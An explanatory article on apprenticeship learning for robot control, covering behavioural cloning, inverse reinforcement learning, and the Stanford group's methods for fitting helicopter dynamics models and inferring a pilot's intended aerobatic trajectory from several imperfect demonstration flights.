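# Learning helicopter and car control from expert demonstrations

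## How a machine can learn control from an expert's demonstrations

Apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning or learning from demonstration, is a family of robotics methods for building a controller with the help of recordings of an expert. Each recording, or demonstration, is a log of the vehicle's position and motion and the pilot's or driver's control inputs at each instant. Engineers have used such logs to make model helicopters fly aerobatics and to make cars park and steer. They use demonstrations because people often know how to demonstrate a task without knowing how to program it, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*.

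To specify an in-place flip, in which a helicopter turns end over end while staying roughly where it is, an engineer would have to write down twelve numbers for the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation at every instant, plus four control inputs. Two of the inputs tip the helicopter forwards or sideways, one sets how fast it turns about its vertical axis, and one changes the pitch of the main rotor blades and so the thrust. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, logged their flights a hundred times a second. At that rate, one second of a flip takes 1,600 numbers. Together, the numbers have to describe a flip that this helicopter can physically perform. Checking that requires an accurate model of how the helicopter responds in all the unusual orientations it passes through during a flip.

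The pilot cannot state these numbers either. Garett Oku, the radio-control pilot who flew for the Stanford group, could fly aerobatics with a helicopter he had never seen before, according to a remark quoted in Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*. His skill is therefore probably not a memorised list of stick positions, since those would differ from one helicopter to the next.

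Drivers also have trouble stating their preferences precisely. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a highway driver balances: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could say how much each item should count. They suggest "personal happiness" as the goal, which is easy to state in English, but no controller can compute it from the positions of the surrounding cars. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) raised the same difficulty by asking his students what they were optimising when they rode a bicycle. Tacit skill is the usual name for an ability that people show in performance but cannot put into rules or numbers.

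### The vocabulary, in a car park

Suppose a driver enters a car park and wants an empty bay she has just passed. She can reverse into it, or drive around the row and enter it forwards.

The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the car at one moment, here its position on the ground, heading and speed. The *control inputs* are the steering angle and the pedals. A *policy* is a rule that gives the control inputs for each state. Abbeel and Ng define it slightly more generally, as a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each state. A *dynamics model* is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and control inputs. If the car is rolling backwards at two metres per second with the wheels straight, the model predicts that it will be 0.2 metres further back after a tenth of a second. A *reward function* scores behaviour, and the controller tries to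 maximise it. Equivalently, the controller can try to minimise a *cost function*. A crude cost function for the car park would count the metres driven and add a fixed penalty *c* for every reversing manoeuvre.

An engineer who has a dynamics model and a cost function can compute the best policy from them, although the computation may be long. The engineer can therefore build a controller from a recording either by fitting the policy directly or by learning the model and cost function and having a planning program compute the policy.

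### Four things to learn from a recording

In *behavioural cloning*, the machine learns which action to take by fitting a policy to pairs of recorded situations and the expert's control inputs. In a car park, the policy might turn a camera image into a steering angle. The log must contain whatever the driver was reacting to. If she braked for a child she saw in the mirror, and the only camera faces forwards, her braking looks arbitrary. The controller must also later meet situations like those in the log, which may not happen. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) notes that ordinary supervised learning assumes predictions have no effect on the world, but the controller's own small errors carry the car into places where the expert never went. A person can test the trained policy by comparing its steering angle with the expert's in a given situation. If the policy is a large neural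 network, there is not much else to inspect, because no single parameter stands for a preference or a physical quantity.

**How the vehicle responds.** Learning the vehicle's response hardly depends on the expert's judgement. The learner compares each state in the log with the next and fits a dynamics model to the changes. A clumsy driver may even be more useful than a graceful one, because the learner can only find out how the car responds to inputs that somebody has tried. In Abbeel and Ng's later helicopter work with Coates, the pilot deliberately made abrupt step inputs on each of the sticks, which reduced the amount of flying needed. The method assumes that the state includes everything that affects the next state, apart from small disturbances. This is known to be false for helicopters, because the air set in motion by the rotor affects the flight but is not represented in the twelve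 numbers that make up the state. But a dynamics model is also the easiest of the four to check, because many of its coefficients have a physical meaning, such as drag, and its predictions can be compared with every recorded flight in metres and degrees.

No pilot flies a perfect flip, but his errors usually differ from one attempt to the next, so ten attempts together may carry more information about the flip he intended than the best one does alone. The learner therefore treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden *intended trajectory* and tries to recover that trajectory. This works only if the flights were all attempts at the same manoeuvre and their errors differ. A fault that the pilot repeats every time will end up in the inferred trajectory. The situation must also recur, which it does for a helicopter in an empty sky but not for a car on a highway, where, as Abbeel and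 Ng observe, the traffic is different each time. The learner produces a path that a person can plot. The pilot can then say whether it is the manoeuvre he meant, and the engineer can test it against the dynamics model.

**The trade-offs behind the path.** If the car park's layout changes, the old path is useless, but the driver's dislike of reversing presumably carries over. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. With the crude cost function above, we can do it by hand. Suppose the driver can reach the bay in 30 metres with one reversing manoeuvre, or in 70 metres without any, and takes the longer route. Then 70 is no more than 30 + *c*, so *c* is at least 40 metres. On another day, roadworks stretch the forward route to 130 metres, and she reverses. Then 30 + *c* is no more than 130, so *c* is at most 100 metres.

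The driver's two choices show that she treats one reversal as equivalent to a detour of between 40 and 100 metres, a preference she could not have stated. Every value in that range explains her choices equally well. More data would not remove all of the ambiguity, because doubling the whole cost function would leave her choices unchanged, and a cost function that is zero everywhere would make any driving optimal.

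This method assumes that the driver acts at least roughly according to some reward function, and that the engineer has listed the right features for it. If the driver went around the row because people were standing behind the car, and the list has no feature for people, the learner will wrongly assign a penalty to reversing. A person can read the resulting weights, which is an advantage over a neural network, but a readable weight may still be the wrong explanation of what the driver did.

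One system can learn several of these things at once. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* describes a controller that learns its dynamics model, target trajectories and reward function parameters from demonstrations. Osa and colleagues divide the field differently, into replicating behaviour and inferring the objectives behind it. They also use "behavioural cloning" more broadly, to include learning trajectories, such as those for helicopter aerobatics. The narrower meaning, which excludes learned trajectories, is more useful for asking what a person can inspect, because inspecting a path is very different from inspecting a neural network.

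### Predictions with a spread

Most of these methods express what they learn as a *probabilistic model*, which gives a prediction and an estimate of how far off it is likely to be. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that the rear bumper will be 2.0 metres from a wall in half a second. The engineer runs the same model over old recordings and finds that its errors average close to zero and have a typical size of 20 centimetres, so the full prediction is 2.0 metres, give or take 0.2. The usual measure of spread is the *variance*, the average of the squared errors (0.04 square metres here), and its square root is the *standard deviation*. Engineers commonly assume that the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, so that about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and about 95 per cent within two.

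These errors are called *noise*, which is a little misleading because very little about a car reversing at walking pace is random. The ground slopes, one tyre is soft, the boot is full of shopping, and the model has no terms for any of it. Noise stands in for everything the engineer left out. Abbeel and colleagues describe the Gaussian term added to each acceleration in their helicopter model as representing noise "or unmodeled effects".

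Treating a model's errors as independent Gaussian noise at each instant is convenient but sometimes wrong. Such noise tends to cancel out, whereas a slope pushes a car the same way for as long as the car is on it. Similarly, a helicopter's rotor gives more lift in forward flight than in a hover at the same blade pitch, and a model that omits this well-known effect errs in the same direction until the helicopter slows down. Pilots also produce persistent errors, since even an expert lets the helicopter drift slowly out of position during aerobatics. Abbeel and colleagues found that independent noise explained this drift poorly, so they added a separate variable for it.

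Once every estimate carries a variance, there is a principled way to combine two of them. Let the estimates be $x_1$ and $x_2$, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and let their errors be independent and zero on average. Put weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. The variance of the mixture is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$, which is smallest when $w = \sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$. That amounts to weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

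$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

In the wall example, the model predicts a distance of 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a parking sensor reads 1.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inverse variances are 25 and 100, so the sensor gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.76 metres with a standard deviation of about 9 centimetres. This is better than either source alone if the variances are correct and the errors are independent. If a shared fault, such as a wrong figure for the car's length, affected both estimates, the formula would still give a standard deviation of 9 centimetres, which would be too small.

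Advice can enter the calculation like a measurement. For the in-place flip, the pilot said the helicopter should stay at a fixed position, and Abbeel and colleagues encoded this as one more noisy observation of the intended path. They gave it some variance because nobody can flip a helicopter perfectly in place. A variance of nearly zero would have pinned the target to a point the helicopter cannot hold, while a very large one would have left the advice with no influence.

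The *Kalman filter* repeats this weighting as a vehicle moves. At each step it predicts the next state with the dynamics model, widens the spread to allow for the model's noise, and then combines the prediction with the newest measurement. A *Kalman smoother* goes back through a finished recording so that each estimate uses later measurements as well as earlier ones. The basic forms of both assume linear dynamics. "Extended" versions approximate nonlinear dynamics as linear around the current estimate.

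All this requires the variances, which are unknown for an intended trajectory. Estimates of the hidden path and the variances depend on each other, so *expectation-maximisation* alternates between them. It starts from a guess at the variances, estimates the path and its remaining uncertainty, uses both to improve the guess, and repeats. No round can make the recordings less probable under the model, but the procedure may settle on a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. In the helicopter work, an extended Kalman smoother estimates the path in each round.

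### Where the methods came from

According to Osa and colleagues, early work on teaching robots by demonstration dealt mainly with steps such as "pick", "move" and "place", and attention turned to the motion itself in the late 1990s. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a human-like robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum. Replaying the human's movement failed, so the robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, and a planner used both to compute the policy. Adding a component that learned corrections directly, without the model, helped compensate for errors in the model's structure. Schaal's *Learning from Demonstration* examined which part of a learning system benefits most from a demonstration and found that, on nonlinear problems in general, only the methods that learned a dynamics model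 learned significantly faster.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They saw the size of this set as the central difficulty, and used a heuristic to choose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng developed an algorithm that doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity. It searches for a policy that scores about as well as the expert on the expert's own unknown reward function, and it can succeed without identifying that function.

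## Modelling a helicopter's motion from piloted flights

In *Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters*, Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng report that their learning program almost always found a controller that hovered very well in simulation, but that the real helicopter did not always fly as well. They attributed the difference to the simulator's dynamics model. For most aeroplanes, an engineer can take such a model from a textbook and fill in the dimensions. No textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications, so at least part of the model has to come from recorded flights.

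### Why helicopters are difficult

A helicopter's main rotor pushes along its own axis, so to move forwards or sideways the pilot has to tilt the whole machine until some of the thrust points that way. The two *cyclic* controls tilt it by varying the pitch angle of each blade during every revolution. The *collective* control sets the thrust by changing the pitch of all the blades together. At a negative angle, the rotor blows air upwards relative to the helicopter, which makes inverted flight possible. A small on-board controller with a gyroscope adjusts the tail rotor to give the rate of turn that the pilot has set. A governor is meant to hold the main rotor at a fixed speed.

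A tilted helicopter does not return to level on its own. If it leans by 5 degrees while its thrust still supports its weight, it accelerates sideways at about 0.86 metres per second squared. After two seconds it has moved 1.7 metres and is travelling at 1.7 metres per second. The pilot therefore has to correct it constantly, and his corrections interfere with each other. The tail rotor pushes the helicopter sideways as well as turning it. Changing the collective can also pitch the nose. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues report in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* that this happened after their sensors shifted the centre of gravity behind the centre of the rotor's thrust.

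The motion of the surrounding air also makes the helicopter harder to model. A hovering rotor pushes air downwards, and blades moving through descending air meet it at a shallower angle and produce less lift. The helicopter gains lift in forward flight because it moves out of this descending air. Its response to a control therefore depends partly on where it has just been.

Several groups had flown helicopters under computer control before the Stanford aerobatics. Bagnell and Schneider achieved a sustained hover in 2001. In work published in 2004, Ng, Kim and colleagues fitted a nonlinear model with random disturbances to flight data, then used it to learn controllers for hovering and some radio-control competition manoeuvres. A separate Stanford paper on hovering upside down appeared the same year. Stanford's project page dates the video of the inverted hover to December 2003.

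### The baseline model

The later Stanford model predicts six accelerations, three along the helicopter's axes and three around them. The axes are fixed to the helicopter's body: $x$ points forwards, $y$ to the right and $z$ down through the floor. Let $v_x, v_y, v_z$ be the velocities along these axes, $p, q, r$ the rates of roll, pitch and yaw, and $u_1$ to $u_4$ the control inputs. Abbeel and colleagues used these equations, here in slightly different notation:

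$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot v_x &= v_y r - v_z q + g_x + A_x v_x + \varepsilon_1\\
\dot v_y &= v_z p - v_x r + g_y + A_y v_y + D_0 + \varepsilon_2\\
\dot v_z &= v_x q - v_y p + g_z + A_z v_z + C_4 u_4 + D_4 + \varepsilon_3\\
\dot p &= B_x p + C_1 u_1 + D_1 + \varepsilon_4\\
\dot q &= B_y q + C_2 u_2 + D_2 + \varepsilon_5\\
\dot r &= B_z r + C_3 u_3 + D_3 + \varepsilon_6
\end{aligned}
$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The terms $g_x, g_y, g_z$ are the components of gravity along the helicopter's axes, and they don't have to be learned because they follow from its orientation. The $A$ coefficients describe drag, the $B$ coefficients describe how quickly a rotation dies away, the $C$ coefficients give the strength of each control, and the $D$ coefficients are constant offsets, such as the sideways push of the tail rotor ($D_0$). Each $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a mean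 of zero. The learner has to find fifteen coefficients and the six noise variances.

Products such as $v_x r$ appear because the axes turn with the helicopter. Suppose it is flying forwards at 10 metres per second and starts yawing to the right at 0.5 radians per second. Its inertia carries it along the old course, so it begins to slide to the left relative to its nose. The term $-v_x r$ gives this sideways acceleration, $-5$ metres per second squared, without any force acting. A model that is linear in the velocities and rates cannot contain such a product, so it misses the sideslip.

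Using body axes also lets data from one orientation inform the model in others, because the forces on the helicopter, once gravity is subtracted, depend very little on which way up it is. In their earlier aerobatics work, Abbeel and colleagues fitted the model for flips and rolls entirely from upright flight, because their sensors were less accurate upside down. The model was still good enough to control the manoeuvres.

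The roll equation can be worked by hand with the invented values $B_x = -4$ per second, $C_1 = 800$ degrees per second squared for full stick, and $D_1 = 8$ degrees per second squared. The helicopter is level and not rolling when the pilot moves the stick a tenth of the way to the right, so $u_1 = 0.1$. The roll acceleration is then $0 + 80 + 8 = 88$ degrees per second squared, and after a tenth of a second the roll rate is 8.8 degrees per second. The damping term is then $-4 \times 8.8 = -35.2$, so the acceleration falls to 52.8, and after another tenth of a second the rate is about 14.1. The rate levels off at $88/4 = 22$ degrees per second, where the damping cancels the stick and the offset. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 degrees per second squared, the first predicted roll rate is 8.8 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 2.

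Adding up the roll rates gives a roll angle of about 17 degrees after one second. At that angle, the model's gravity term $g_y$ accelerates the helicopter sideways at about 2.8 metres per second squared. Adding up the accelerations gives the sideways velocity, and adding up the velocities gives the change in position that results from the single roll command. An error in $C_1$ would carry through both of these steps.

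### Fitting the coefficients

For the baseline model, the pilot flew for 20 minutes while the system logged the state and controls at 100 hertz, producing about 120,000 samples. The Stanford group could reuse this data for every new manoeuvre.

The abrupt stick steps in these flights help determine how quickly the helicopter reacts. In the roll example, if the pilot only moves the stick slowly, the helicopter is always close to its steady roll rate, which is 200 times the stick position plus 2. Doubling $B_x$, $C_1$ and $D_1$ together makes the modelled helicopter react twice as fast but leaves that steady rate unchanged, so the original and doubled values would fit the log about equally well. Their predictions differ just after a sudden step, and a few such steps are enough to tell them apart.

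Since the unknown coefficients enter the equations linearly, ordinary least squares can find them in less than a second. It picks the values that minimise the squared error in the accelerations predicted at each instant. But a controller plans seconds ahead, and small persistent errors add up over that time. A steady acceleration error of 0.5 metres per second squared puts the velocity out by only 0.05 metres per second after a tenth of a second, which is easy to mistake for noise. After two seconds, the velocity is out by 1 metre per second and the position by 1 metre.

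The alternative is to fit the model to its own simulations. Start the model from a recorded state $s_t$, feed it the pilot's recorded inputs, and compare each simulated state $\hat s_{t+h|t}$ with what the helicopter actually did. The fitting procedure then looks for coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert \hat s_{t+h|t}-s_{t+h}\right\rVert^2 .$$

This is harder to solve because each simulated state depends on the coefficients through all the earlier ones. Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng used an approximation. In each round, they simulated with the current coefficients, treated the simulated states as fixed, solved the remaining least-squares problem, and moved the coefficients part of the way towards the solution. The procedure appeared to converge within 30 rounds.

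They compared it with CIFER (Comprehensive Identification from Frequency Responses), the helicopter industry's standard tool. CIFER fits the frequencies in the flight log instead of the sequence of states. It can therefore give less weight to frequencies where it estimates more noise, but it can fit only linear models. The comparison used two helicopters, with one flight for training and another for testing on each. The XCell Tempest, an aerobatic competition model, had 800 seconds of training data and 540 of test data. The larger Bergen Industrial Twin had 110 seconds of each. They cut the test flights into two-second windows, started every model from the true state in each window, and measured how far the simulation strayed from the recorded flight.

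| Model | Fitting method | Result in the two-second tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One-step least squares | Worse than the same model fitted to simulations |
| Linear | CIFER | Worse than the same model fitted to simulations |
| Linear | Simulation error | Best of the linear models |
| Acceleration-based | One-step least squares | Worse than the same model fitted to simulations |
| Acceleration-based | Simulation error | Best overall |

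The acceleration-based model's lead came mostly from the Tempest data, which included circles and other patterns flown away from hover. The Bergen had stayed mostly near hover, where a linear approximation causes less error. Simulation fitting was also slow. It took an hour and twenty minutes on the Tempest data, compared with about five minutes for CIFER, and a further search to refine the result took another four hours.

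By 2010, Abbeel and colleagues were making the more modest claim that simulation fitting performed "as well as" CIFER on linear models. They added that it had led to better control in some experiments, but that plain least squares had often been accurate enough. One test flight per helicopter is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The stronger reason not to use CIFER is that it cannot fit the nonlinear terms needed to model sideslip.

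### Where the model breaks down

The 2010 paper acknowledges that its equations leave out a good deal. In the model, each control affects only one axis, always with the same strength, although the real controls are coupled and their strength varies with the airflow. Drag is proportional to speed, whereas in most physical models it is proportional to the square of speed. The model also ignores the flapping of the blades and the small motors that move them, and does not explicitly represent the gyroscope loop on the tail rotor.

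Some of the omissions were deliberate and followed trials. A body spinning about two axes at once should start to turn about the third, and other helicopter models include terms for this. The Stanford group tried these terms extensively and saw no improvement. In the earlier aerobatics paper, they supposed that their helicopter never rotated quickly about two axes at once. In 2010 they suggested that the fast-spinning rotor might dominate the helicopter's rotational inertia. The flight data did not show which explanation, if either, was right. The earlier paper did include an explicit term for the extra lift in forward flight, which mattered for *funnels*, manoeuvres in which the helicopter flies sideways round a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre.

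The group still used the simpler equations to design good controllers for hover, inverted hover, forward flight and funnels, in which the helicopter settles into a steady condition. It never settles during aggressive aerobatics, and the predicted vertical acceleration was wrong by up to 3g (about 29 metres per second squared) in some of those manoeuvres. An error this large lasting a fifth of a second would put the predicted vertical speed out by nearly 6 metres per second.

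Abbeel and colleagues accepted that more elaborate equations might remove some of the error, but they thought the main limitation was the state, whose twelve numbers describe the helicopter as a rigid body and leave out the airflow. A helicopter can have the same twelve values in still air and in the turbulent air left by its previous flip but accelerate differently, so no formula that uses only those values can predict both accelerations correctly.

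The group inferred this, since they had no measurements of the airflow. The inference fits the pattern of success in steady flight and failure elsewhere, because the air also settles in a steady manoeuvre and constant coefficients can account for its average effect. One remedy is to give the model a record of past states, which it might use to estimate the airflow. The group judged this difficult in general, because someone has to choose how far back to look and data are sparse in some kinds of flight. They instead learned corrections specific to each moment of a known manoeuvre.

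### Learning without deliberate exploration

A model that is accurate everywhere needs data from everywhere the helicopter can fly. The E³ algorithm, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, collects such data by steering a system towards poorly modelled states until the model is accurate wherever the system can go. On a helicopter, some of those states are crashes. Abbeel and Ng describe their first crash in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005). A human pilot was exploring the limits of the flight envelope by pushing the sticks through their full range, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

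They proved that deliberate exploration is unnecessary if a teacher demonstrates the task first. Their procedure fits a model to the teacher's flights, computes the best policy for that model, and tries it on the real system, so every test flight is an attempt to do the task well. The procedure stops once the policy performs about as well as the teacher. Until then, it adds each new flight to the data and repeats the cycle.

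The argument runs as follows. With enough demonstrations, the model correctly predicts how well the teacher's own policy would score. The computed policy is optimal in the model, so the model must give it at least the teacher's score. If it then does worse in reality, the model has overestimated it, which can only happen if the policy visits states where the model is wrong. But the failed flight has just supplied data from those very states. Such corrections can happen only a limited number of times before no important errors remain. With high probability, the procedure therefore ends with a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

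$$U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_T) - \alpha,$$

where $U$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $\alpha$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The teacher need not even be good. Poor demonstrations will do, provided that they pass through the states a good policy would use.

The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the polynomials are enormous. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions and ten time steps, where the reward at each step is at most 1, the proof uses more than ten trillion demonstrations to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95 per cent confidence. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice the Stanford group never needed more than three rounds. The theorem helps explain why the procedure tends to work, but it is no use for deciding how many flights to record.

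It limits the number of test flights that fall short of the teacher, but any of those flights could end in a crash, so it does not guarantee safety either. Abbeel and Ng argue from experience that policies designed to fly well are gentler than policies designed to explore. Of the many dozens they had flown, none had made the deliberate, jerky movements that the pilot made before the crash.

The proof also assumes that some setting of the coefficients makes the model exactly right. For systems with continuous states, it requires the next state to be a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus Gaussian noise. The 2010 paper calls this "highly unlikely" for the helicopter, and the 3g errors support that.

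### When no available model is right

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what remains of the guarantee without that assumption. They began with the simplest approach, which collects one batch of data, fits a model, and computes a policy $\hat\pi$. Its expected cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')\big)\,K\,\epsilon_{\text{model}} .$$

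Here $\pi'$ is any policy one might want to match, such as the pilot's. The two $\epsilon$ terms are the planning error and the model's prediction error on its training data, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the costs and on how far ahead they are counted. The factor $c(\pi)$ measures how much more often a policy visits some situation than that situation appears in the training data. If the data come from the pilot, $c(\pi')$ is small for policies similar to the pilot's.

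The factor $c(\hat\pi)$ can make the bound useless, because it has no upper limit if the new policy spends time in situations that the pilot never entered. A planner that minimises predicted cost tends to produce such policies, because the model may predict costs that are far too low where data are scarce. A small average error on recorded flights is therefore poor evidence that a controller built on the model will fly the helicopter.

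To remedy this, Ross and Bagnell collect data in rounds, as Abbeel and Ng did, but draw half of each round from the current policy and half from the expert or another good source. This adapts DAgger, a method for training policies to copy an expert, and removes $c(\hat\pi)$ from the bound. The even split matters because an imperfect model can't fit all the data accurately. If expert data come only at the start, later flights gradually outnumber them, and the model can become less accurate in the states reached during good flying.

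Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. The "expert" was a controller computed from the simulator's true equations. One of the hovering tests delayed the controls by one time step, so the current state no longer contained everything needed to predict the next, a mild version of the airflow problem. The half-and-half method clearly beat the single batch in both hovering tests and in a nose-in funnel of four full circles. In hovering, it eventually beat the expert too. It also performed well with all three sources of exploration data, whereas the single batch did well with only one of them in hovering. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to the lack of expert data after the first round.

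All of this took place in simulation, where demonstrations are easy to generate. With a real helicopter, the pilot would have to keep flying demonstrations, or the engineers would need a large stock of recorded flights. The guarantee also holds only if some model in the chosen family fits the pooled data well. Otherwise, the method may not find a good policy, and the engineer needs a better family of models.

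### Neural networks with a memory

*Deep learning helicopter dynamics models* (Punjani and Abbeel, 2015) uses a neural network to predict a helicopter's present acceleration from the last half-second of states and controls. The helicopter's recent motion largely determines the airflow around it, so this history can partly substitute for the missing airflow measurements. Punjani and Abbeel also name the flexibility of the airframe and the behaviour of the engine as hidden influences.

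The network consists of rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For any half-second of flight, only some units are active, and the network's prediction is then a linear function of its input. Different kinds of flight activate different units, which gives different linear functions. Training therefore divides flight into regions and fits a local model to each at the same time, without manoeuvre labels.

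Punjani reports in *Machine Learning for Helicopter Dynamics Models* that the network improved acceleration prediction on real flight data by 58 per cent over the previous best methods, measured by root-mean-square error. The improvement was 60 per cent for vertical acceleration, which was the hardest to predict, as it had been for the Stanford model. Two of the three models it beat, the "linear lag" and "quadratic lag" models, also used past states, judging by their names, so the gain probably does not come from using them alone.

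The results support the airflow explanation but don't prove it, since history would help with any hidden influence that changes slowly. Punjani and Abbeel found that both the network and the linear acceleration model still had their largest overall errors on aggressive freestyle flying. The 58 per cent figure also refers only to acceleration at a single instant. A controller has to simulate ahead by feeding the network its own predictions, so an error in one step corrupts the history used for the next.

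*Towards Gaussian Process Models of Complex Rotorcraft Dynamics* (Jackson, Jump and Green, 2018) uses a Gaussian process to model a full-size helicopter, the Bo105. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new situation with recorded ones, and its uncertainty estimate typically grows as the recordings become less similar. The model predicted the helicopter's pitch, roll and yaw rates with a smaller root-mean-square error than a physics-based model built in the simulation package FLIGHTLAB. A journal paper by Jackson applies the approach to flight-test measurements and adds the vertical response. It models each rotation's response only to its own control, which leaves out the coupling between axes that a pilot has to manage.

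## Inferring the manoeuvre the pilot intended from several imperfect flights

To correct their baseline model at each moment of a manoeuvre, the Stanford group needed a target path and a way to match the same stage of the manoeuvre in different flights. They recorded several flights and tried to infer the path the pilot had been aiming for in all of them. A single flight would not do as the target because a controller that learns from one demonstration can at best repeat it, mistakes included, as Coates, Abbeel and Ng pointed out in the workshop abstract *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*. Replaying the pilot's stick movements would not work either. Coates explained in the news report *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation* (2008) that a slight cross breeze or the weight of the remaining fuel makes every flight different.

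### Why averaging the flights fails

The obvious method, averaging the recorded states and controls at each instant, can erase the manoeuvre if the recordings are not aligned in time. Suppose a helicopter rocks from side to side at a constant height, tilting up to 30 degrees each way. The pilot flies this identically twice, but the second recording runs half a period behind the first. Whenever the helicopter leans left in one recording, it leans equally far right in the other, so the average is a helicopter that stays level throughout.

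The averaged controls also contradict the averaged motion. At a tilt of 30 degrees, only part of the thrust points upwards, so the rotor has to produce about 1.15 times the helicopter's weight to hold its height. Both recordings contain this extra thrust at the same moments, so their average does too. No helicopter can fly the averaged recording, because it shows a level helicopter staying at a constant height with enough thrust to accelerate it upwards at about 1.5 metres per second squared.

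Matching the timing of the flights recovers the manoeuvre but does not make their average flyable. Suppose the helicopter, again holding its height, tilts by 20 degrees in one flight and 40 degrees in the other at the same stage of the manoeuvre. This takes thrusts of 1.06 and 1.31 times its weight. Averaging gives a tilt of 30 degrees and a thrust of 1.18 times the weight, which is slightly more than the helicopter needs to hold its height at that tilt. It would accelerate upwards at about 0.26 metres per second squared and be half a metre too high after two seconds. Any method that only averages will have this error, because thrust and tilt combine nonlinearly, so the estimate has to include the helicopter's dynamics.

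### A model of how the recordings arose

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, wrote down a *generative model*, which is a probabilistic description of how one hidden intended trajectory could have produced all the recorded flights. Let $z_t$ be the twelve state numbers and four control inputs at step $t$ of the intended trajectory, and let $y^k_j$ be the same sixteen numbers in sample $j$ of flight $k$. In slightly changed notation, the model is:

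$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{t+1} &= f(z_t) + b_t + \varepsilon^{(z)}_t && \text{(dynamics)}\\
b_{t+1} &= b_t + \varepsilon^{(b)}_t && \text{(bias)}\\
d^k_{j+1} &= d^k_j + \varepsilon^{(d)}_j && \text{(drift)}\\
a_t &= h(z_t) + \varepsilon^{(a)}_t && \text{(advice)}\\
y^k_j &= z_{\tau^k_j} + d^k_j + \varepsilon^{(y)}_j && \text{(recording)}\\
\tau^k_{j+1} &= \tau^k_j + 1,\ 2 \text{ or } 3 && \text{(timing)}
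\end{aligned}
$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, and each kind of noise has its own variance.

The function $f$ is the baseline dynamics model, fitted to general flight data. It makes a path improbable if the helicopter could not fly it. It also predicts that the controls will stay where they are, so the model favours smooth stick movements. The noise term allows for the baseline model's errors, so Coates and colleagues say that $f$ does not need to be particularly accurate.

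The bias $b_t$ corrects $f$ at one stage of the manoeuvre. For every recorded step, the learner subtracts the baseline prediction from what the helicopter did and treats the difference as a noisy reading of the bias. If all the flights show the same error at the same stage, the bias accounts for it, and the intended trajectory then has to follow the corrected model. An error that appears in only one flight is mostly treated as noise. The model also assumes that the bias changes slowly, so the bias does not follow every sudden change in the data. In the helicopter experiments, each of the six predicted accelerations had its own bias.

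The drift $d^k$ is separate for each flight and applies only to position. Suppose the pilot lets the helicopter stay three metres too far east for ten seconds. At a hundred samples a second, a model without drift would treat this as a thousand independent pieces of evidence that he meant to be there. With the drift term, the model treats most of the offset as a single, slowly changing error. Coates and colleagues still treat the remaining errors as independent, although they acknowledge that successive samples of a flight are correlated.

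The drift term cannot remove an error that all the flights share, such as a wind that carries each of them three metres east. The pilot's advice has to correct that. The function $h$ picks out some feature of the intended trajectory, and $a_t$ is the value that the pilot says it should have. For the advice to flip in place, the feature is the position and its value is zero, and the group used the same advice for rolls and tic-tocs. (In a *tic-toc*, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum.)

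The group gave other advice for an *airshow*, a rapid sequence of different manoeuvres. Its loops should lie in a single vertical plane, for example, and its *hurricane*, a fast backward funnel, in a horizontal one. In symbols, the advice for a plane is

$$c = N^\top p(z_t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $p(z_t)$ is the position, $N$ is an arrow perpendicular to the plane, and $c$ is a constant that fixes where the plane lies. The formula measures only the distance from the plane. It has no effect on the shape of the path within it, so the advice for a loop contains nothing about how round the loop should be.

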